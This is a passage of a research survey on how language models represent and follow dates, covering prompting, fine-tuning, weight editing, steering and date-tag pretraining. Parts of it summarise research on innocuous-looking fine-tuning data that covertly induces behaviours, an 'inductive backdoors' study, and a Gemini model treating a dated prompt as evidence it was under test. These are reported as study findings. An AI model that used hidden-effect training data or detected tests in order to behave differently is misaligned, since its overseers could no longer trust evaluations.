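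Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the examples with shifted years and weight editing, which changes a small fraction of a model's internal numbers to alter a particular association. The table shows the associative year that each method produced in versions of OLMo2-1B.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted examples | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
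| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

The shifted examples moved the associative year exactly to its target in only one of eight cases. They moved it close to 2041 and most of the way to 2058, but for all four past targets it ended at 2020. Moving a model forward may be easier because its training text contains many sentences like "In 2010 there were" and few about 2040, so it has less to unlearn about the future.

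Weight editing could change either the year a model stated or the year its verb tenses implied, but not both at once. Edits aimed at the stated year hit all eight targets but left the year implied by tense near the present. Edits aimed at tense came within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. For example, one edited model used verbs as if it were 1988 but still gave the year as 2023.

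Larger models do not consistently score higher. With a dated system prompt, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time, but the associative year matched for 1.1% of targets with the 9B model and 53.3% with the 27B model. Gemma 3 4B did better on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%). These scores count only exact matches, so a model that was one year off for every target would score zero.

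An article dated March 1995 might still describe 1997 in the past tense ("In 1997 there were"), so anyone checking a dated prompt should look at the verbs attached to later years as well as the stated year.

Despite these results, a prompt may still produce a convincing article from 1995. Verb tense is one signal among many, and the prose of the best recent models sounds only a few years too modern for the requested date. Tense can also vary separately from the rest of a sentence. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes changing tense in Llama 3 8B by altering its internal activity, and gives examples from Qwen 2 7B in which the verb's aspect changes (from "cried" to "was crying", for example) while its tense and the topic stay the same.

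The prompting in this test could also have been stronger. The date appeared only in the system prompt, where Phan and Nguyen found that it often has less effect than in the question, and the test included no period prose. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

### Swapping one year for another inside a model

A model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list at every layer. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in these lists that controls tense. They ran OLMo2-7B on pairs of phrases such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2050, there", then copied only the second run's value along that direction into the first run. If the next verb changes from "was" to "will", the model is using the information along that direction to choose the tense.

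They found a direction that worked from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of cases, the same as the share of pairs in which the tense should not have changed, so the random direction had no effect. Copying from "In summary there" mostly failed too.

Copying from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", where the numbers are not years, worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers but only about a third of the time by layer 22. The early layers seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year, and later layers seem to depend more on whether it is one. This is better evidence than Bai and colleagues' probes could give, because the copying changes what the model writes.

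For the stated year, the researchers instead switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time and one token at a time. In the same test for tense, the early layers at the year itself and the late layers at the final token mattered most. For the stated year, the parts that mattered depended on the wording, such as whether the prompt used "What is the current year?" or "Current year:". The first token was often the most important, even when it had nothing to do with time.

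They conclude that the stated year has no consistent pathway. That is plausible, but switching off a few layers could miss a pathway spread across many parts of the model. They also traced both years in only one model.

### Parts of a model that handle dated facts

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that match a fact to a year. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a few "temporal heads" among the model's attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another). These heads mattered for prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" but not for facts that never change. The table shows average scores before and after the researchers switched these heads off.

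| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The effect is specific to dated facts, but the models kept most of their ability to handle them, so these heads cannot be the only parts that process dates. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Historical framing without a written year may therefore activate some of the same components as a date stamp.

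Park and colleagues could also correct an answer by strengthening one head. They recorded the head's activity on prompts that the model answered correctly for a given year, then added it to the head's activity on a prompt that the model got wrong. In their example, the model's answer for Russia's president changed from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev. The year in all these prompts specifies when a fact held, as in an "as of" question, so the heads may have nothing to do with the year a model treats as the present.

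*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) studied features, which are units within a model that each respond to a recognisable kind of input. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features responded to years in general. Reversing the activity of these features lowered the model's score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. Reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74.

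The researchers also found about 40 features for each year and made them five times stronger, to shift the answer toward that year when the question named none. For 2022, this raised the score from 0.02 to 0.15, compared with 0.42 when the question named the year. For 2024, it raised the score from 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.15 when the question named the year. Naming the year in the prompt therefore worked better than strengthening the features. This may be partly because the question still contained words such as "current", which counteracted the stronger features.

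Some features responded to subjects, such as the coronavirus pandemic or the names of public figures, rather than to dates. Some of these responded only to people and events from particular years. This fits the idea that a predictor estimates the date of a text from its contents as well as its heading. But the feature labels come from automatic descriptions that Govindan and colleagues did not fully check, and the pattern was weak in Llama 3.2 1B.

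### Steering a model towards a period

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, steering matched Llama 2's facts to a given time about as well as fine-tuning did. For smaller models and facts they knew well, it could work better than either fine-tuning or putting a date in the prompt. So, at least for facts, steering can work better than the later experiment with single features suggests.

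*Time Travel Engine* applies the method to whole periods. In its simplest version, a model performs the same writing tasks under a prompt describing an old era and a prompt describing the modern one. The difference between its average activity in the two cases is the era's pattern v. At a given layer, the method then replaces the activity h with

h′ = h + λ × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the size of h and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The added pattern is therefore 5 to 15% as large as the activity already there. With the pattern for Early Modern English, which covers 1500 to 1700, a Qwen model answered a question about the good life with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first".

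The paper describes the leakage as low, but in its full results, between 19% and 45% of the people and things in the output came from after the target era, across four models and four versions of the method. These figures are averages over three eras, and individual answers differed widely. They compare versions of steering with each other, not with an ordinary dated prompt.

Style and knowledge are also hard to separate. Removing the part of the pattern linked to old-fashioned style raised leakage from 21% to 31% in Gemma 2 9B with one version of the method, but lowered it slightly in a Qwen model with another. For some models, old-fashioned language may therefore help keep out later knowledge, which would be a reason to combine a date with period prose. But the English of the oldest periods differs so much from modern English that the result may not hold for 1913, let alone 1995.

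### Models that dispute the date

Other evidence also suggests that models have an implicit present. *The Other Mind* (2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are. Larger models tended to rate years as more alike the further they were from a point around 2025, much as distant objects look closer together. The paper warns that other factors also influence the estimates of this point.

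An implicit present can conflict with the real date. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release, its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Its training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, its replies acknowledged the correct date and included an apology. Van Adrichem and colleagues also quote a September 2025 post by Willison about Google's Nano Banana, which treated December 2024 as a future date despite its documented knowledge cutoff of June 2025.

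The problem persisted in February 2026, when *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) described the author's use of Gemini 3.0 Pro at work. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its written reasoning treated the news reports from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. In another conversation, it took the current date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

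These are anecdotes about one company's models, and all of them concern dates that seemed too late to the model. They resemble Hubinger and colleagues' observation that GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text from the future as fiction. A past date could produce the same reaction for a different reason. An AI assistant has good grounds to doubt that it is running in 1995, so it might treat the date as a premise to play along with.

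## Training models to follow dates and period cues

Most language models learn what a date means from a mixture of dated and undated text. A developer can strengthen the link between dates and facts by putting the right date in front of every training text, or by fine-tuning a model on answers from a single year. Both methods help a model choose facts from the intended time, although the gains over a well-written prompt can be small. Fine-tuning can also accidentally make a model answer as if it were in another period, even when the examples contain no date.

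### A year in front of every sentence

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tested date prefixes on T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text. They collected a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2020 and dated them using the web addresses or the pages' code. They trained on the articles up to 2018 and kept the rest for testing.

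They split the articles into sentences, hid a name or date in each, and put the year of publication in front. A training line then looks like this:

year: 2017 The pound faces pressure from the US, but the _X_ election could hit euro

The model has to predict the hidden text, "French". It learns P(y | x, t), the probability of the hidden text y given the rest of the sentence x and the year t. Without the year, it can learn only an average over all the years in its training data.

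In a simplified example, a model trains on equal amounts of news from nine years. The footballer Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid in eight of those years and for Juventus in one. A model that never sees the year would give Real Madrid a probability of 8/9, whichever year the user has in mind. If the year comes before each text, the statements about his club no longer conflict, because the model can link each club to the right years.

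After 300,000 training steps, Dhingra and colleagues compared this dated model with an undated one trained on the same articles, and with nine models each trained on a single year. They wrote 50,310 fill-in questions about facts that change, such as a player's club or a city's mayor, and kept 70% for the test. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, up to a maximum of 100. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about hidden text in news articles, and lower is better.

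| Model | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Dated | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

The dated model did best on every measure in the table, but it beat the undated model by only 1.5 points on facts from the training years. The undated model apparently received no year in the test either, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the date from the benefit of having learned what the prefix means. An ordinary phrase such as "In 2014" might have given the undated model part of the gain.

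The benefit of the prefix grew with model size, from nothing in the smallest version to 2.1 points in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. The same training may therefore help a current model more.

The prefix changed the period of some answers. For 2011, the dated model named David Cameron as the head of the UK government, while the undated one named Theresa May, who took office in 2016. T5's original training data came from April 2019, when May was prime minister, so the dated model had probably learned about her too, but the prefix led it to give the older fact. Dhingra and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference. The answers are also only a few words long, and the same prefix might still leave a whole article in modern style.

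The prefix gives the year of publication, which may differ from the year of the events in the sentence. Only about 4% of the news sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so the prefix gave nearly all the others a date that the text lacked. The publication year dates facts only approximately, but it is the right date for temporal conditioning, because a user who asks for an article from 1995 wants to specify when the author was writing.

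Dates also helped the model retain older knowledge during later training. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the undated model improved on 2019 and got worse on 2010–18. The dated model got only slightly worse on the earlier years, as long as no more than 60% of the additional training examples came from 2019. It seems to have kept knowledge from different periods somewhat separate.

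### Tags and experts in later models

A stricter approach disables the parts of a model that learned from later text. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a system of "experts", each trained on a two-year slice of text. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off the experts trained on text from after that date, so they cannot contribute to the answer. The system scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of similar size, which received the date in the question, and reduced errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. However, each expert learns from only a small part of the data. The nine yearly models did worse than the dated model at predicting news text for the same reason.

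Developers have also trained models on documents tagged with their source. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a 2019 model called CTRL was trained on documents that began with "control codes", such as the website a text came from, and users could steer its output by choosing a code. The 2025 paper uses metadata in training at modern scale and examines the effect on later tasks.

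*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes a similar method that puts metadata in front of 90% of the documents and leaves the other 10% without it, so that the model can still handle text without metadata. The model is trained to predict the document but not the tag, as with the year prefix in T5. Hubinger and colleagues, in their tag proposal, also wanted to use empty tags to find out what date a model infers. A model that has never been trained to predict tags may be unable to supply the date, even if it follows tags well.

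Tags can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages generated from formal rules. Models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring hidden properties of the text from a short prompt, but did about equally well with a longer one. If this carries over to dates, a model trained with date tags might be worse at dating an untagged text from its first few lines, and users who rely on period prose would need to supply a longer passage.

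These metadata studies are mainly about general performance, and the two 2025 studies of real text are not specifically about dates. T5's short answers are therefore still the clearest evidence that changing a date tag changes the output.

### Fine-tuning a model to a year

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer as of a chosen year. They used tables from Wikipedia to build 20,148 undated questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best.

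For the prompted version, they added "as of year [chosen year], the answer is" to each question, along with five examples answered for that year. For the fine-tuned version, they trained the model on 5,000 questions and their answers for the chosen year, without stating the year. They picked questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, because they wanted to change which facts it used rather than teach it new ones.

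The table shows F1 scores for Llama 2 70B. Each row gives the target year, and the last two columns show how well the model's answers match the correct ones for 2021 and 2022.

| Method | Match with 2021 answers | Match with 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No target year | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| Fine-tuning for 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning for 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 |

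Fine-tuning beat the prompt by 3.3 points for 2021 but by only 0.5 for 2022, so a good prompt achieved most of the effect. The fine-tuned model, however, needs no date in the prompt.

The model also learned something more general than the training answers. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger for questions that resembled the training ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained on answers from random years instead, the model's answers did not shift to a recent year.

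The method works for earlier years too. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the model's score on that year's answers to as much as 2.8 times the original. The original model was given no target year, so this comparison does not show how well a prompt for 2010 would have done. Of the years Zhao and colleagues tried, 2019 was the easiest to reach. They suggest that very recent facts are harder because the training data contain less text about them.

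In one control experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2 on a standard set of questions from Google searches shifted its answers towards 2017, even though the researchers had not selected the questions by year. They suspect this happened because the people who built the set relied on information from around that time. A developer who fine-tunes a model on an old collection of questions may therefore unintentionally shift the period its answers reflect.

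A model that gives the answers for 2010 may still treat 2010 as the past. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that fine-tuning on shifted years changed the year a model stated, but when the target year was in the past, the model still used verb tenses as if the present were around 2020. Zhao and colleagues tested only short factual answers, which cannot reveal this mismatch between stated year and tense.

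Fine-tuning can also teach a model to play a historical person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes training data for 15 characters, including a Charles Darwin with no knowledge of science after 1882. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Darwin's replies under a prompt that set this limit. Such a prompt is a weak safeguard, so later knowledge could still shape the replies and enter the training data.

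Training on old text does not automatically teach a model to follow dates either. Underwood and colleagues report that the base version of Talkie-1930 sounded about 30 years too modern for the dates requested in *Chronologic*. Instruction tuning reduced the error to 13 years, though some of this improvement may come from handling the test's prompts better.

### Bird names and houseplants

The accidental move to 2017 came from training answers that reflected a particular time. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a more striking case from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which fine-tuning on outdated bird names made a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century. Most people who use such names are writers from the past, so this fits the idea that a model infers a whole author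 from a narrow clue, then applies the inferred period to questions unrelated to birds.

Ye and colleagues automated the search for such side effects. Their software generates sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tunes a small model on each set and tests how its behaviour changes. They looked for sets that appear ordinary but produce one of eight target behaviours, and found more than 500 sets for each behaviour. One target was behaving like a person living in the nineteenth century.

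They tested this with 81 questions. Nine ask for the year, and the others cover subjects such as current events, everyday life and whether the model is a chatbot. One asks where most people buy their food. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Clearly and consistently from the nineteenth century | 1 |
| From another past era, or from the nineteenth century with a slip | 0.5 |
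| Some period detail, but no consistent past viewpoint | 0.2 |
| Modern, or without any real sign of a past period | 0 |

The original model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored exactly 0. Ye and colleagues accepted a training set if the fine-tuned model scored higher than that and gave at least three answers that scored above 0.

Their published example contains advice on yellowing houseplant leaves, stripped screws, puppies that chew furniture, savings accounts and packing for a trip. None of the rows they print mentions the past. After this training, the model scored 0.030, with 6 of the 81 answers above 0. When asked roughly what year it lived in, the model answered, "I'm in the 1950s, but I still have a lot of old-fashioned gadgets." Other answers gave the year as around 1892 and the early 1900s.

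These three answers were the best of the six, and each scored 0.5. The individual scores therefore have to be four of 0.5 and two of 0.2:

(4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) / 81 ≈ 0.030

No answer was clearly from the nineteenth century, and the model did not settle on one period. It may have become less sure of the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the stated year becomes stable only with assistant training, so a small amount of further training could make it less stable without giving the model a nineteenth-century outlook. Ye and colleagues chose this training set partly because it looked natural and three other models had failed to predict its effect, so other sets may work better. But scores for this behaviour were also low, averaging a few hundredths or less, across the most natural-looking sets from one of their main search methods.

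Of the training sets for this behaviour, 85% also produced it in all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The test was lenient, however, since a model only had to score significantly above its own starting level. Ye and colleagues used a stricter test for a later collection covering 18 behaviours, because fine-tuning on ordinary examples was sometimes enough to pass the original one. When they repeated the training for 540 sets in that collection, only 66% passed a second time.

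A model can name an old date and still mention a modern fact, but the scores don't show how often this happens. An answer that gives the year as 1892 and treats the internet as current should score 0, the same as a fully modern answer. An answer with one stray modern term might score 0.5, the same as a consistent answer from the 1920s. Counting old dates and modern facts separately would reveal answers that contain both.

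Training on 150 examples about houseplants and screws changes how a model answers, but there is little reason to think it removes what the model knows about later times. Training only on old text has a much deeper effect. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked about a computer, their model, which was trained on nineteenth-century text, described a diseased lung, apparently because its texts linked computation with medical statistics. GPT-5.1 gave the modern definition, and a modern model that has picked up a nineteenth-century manner could still draw on it.

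### What the tag proposal would need

The proposal by Hubinger and colleagues depends on tags that are always genuine. News articles suit it well because they usually carry a publication date that software can extract. Much other text has no such date, or carries the date of a later copy.

The tags also have to cover the period the user wants. Dhingra and colleagues had few articles from before 2004, so a model trained on their data could learn little about the prefix "year: 1995". Extending the training period back to 2004 slightly reduced the dated model's accuracy on 2010–18, and they suggest that longer periods need larger models. A developer could add scanned newspapers and books, but would then have to distinguish each text's original date from the date of its scan.

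Accurate tags in the original training may not be enough if later training introduces other clues about the period. The bird names and the Google questions both shifted a model's period without including a date. Such clues can be hard to spot. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers some of their training sets, and in 63% of cases the researchers named a behaviour that the set produced, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A developer would have to check the model's period after every stage of training, since reading the examples may not reveal a problem.

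A tag is hardest for a model to follow when the rest of the prompt is unlike anything that carried that tag in training. Safety researchers would need a model to do this if they used a 1995 tag to request research that nobody did in 1995. The T5 experiments include only mild versions of the problem. The prefixes for 2019 and 2020 were new to the dated model, yet it handled them better than the undated model did. It did so mainly by carrying forward facts that had not changed, and no model predicted the facts that had changed.

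A more direct test would put "year: 2012" in front of a passage that mentions the Covid pandemic. A model that relied entirely on the tag would continue the passage as if it dated from 2012, while one that used all the evidence might treat the tag as false and draw on all its information about later years.
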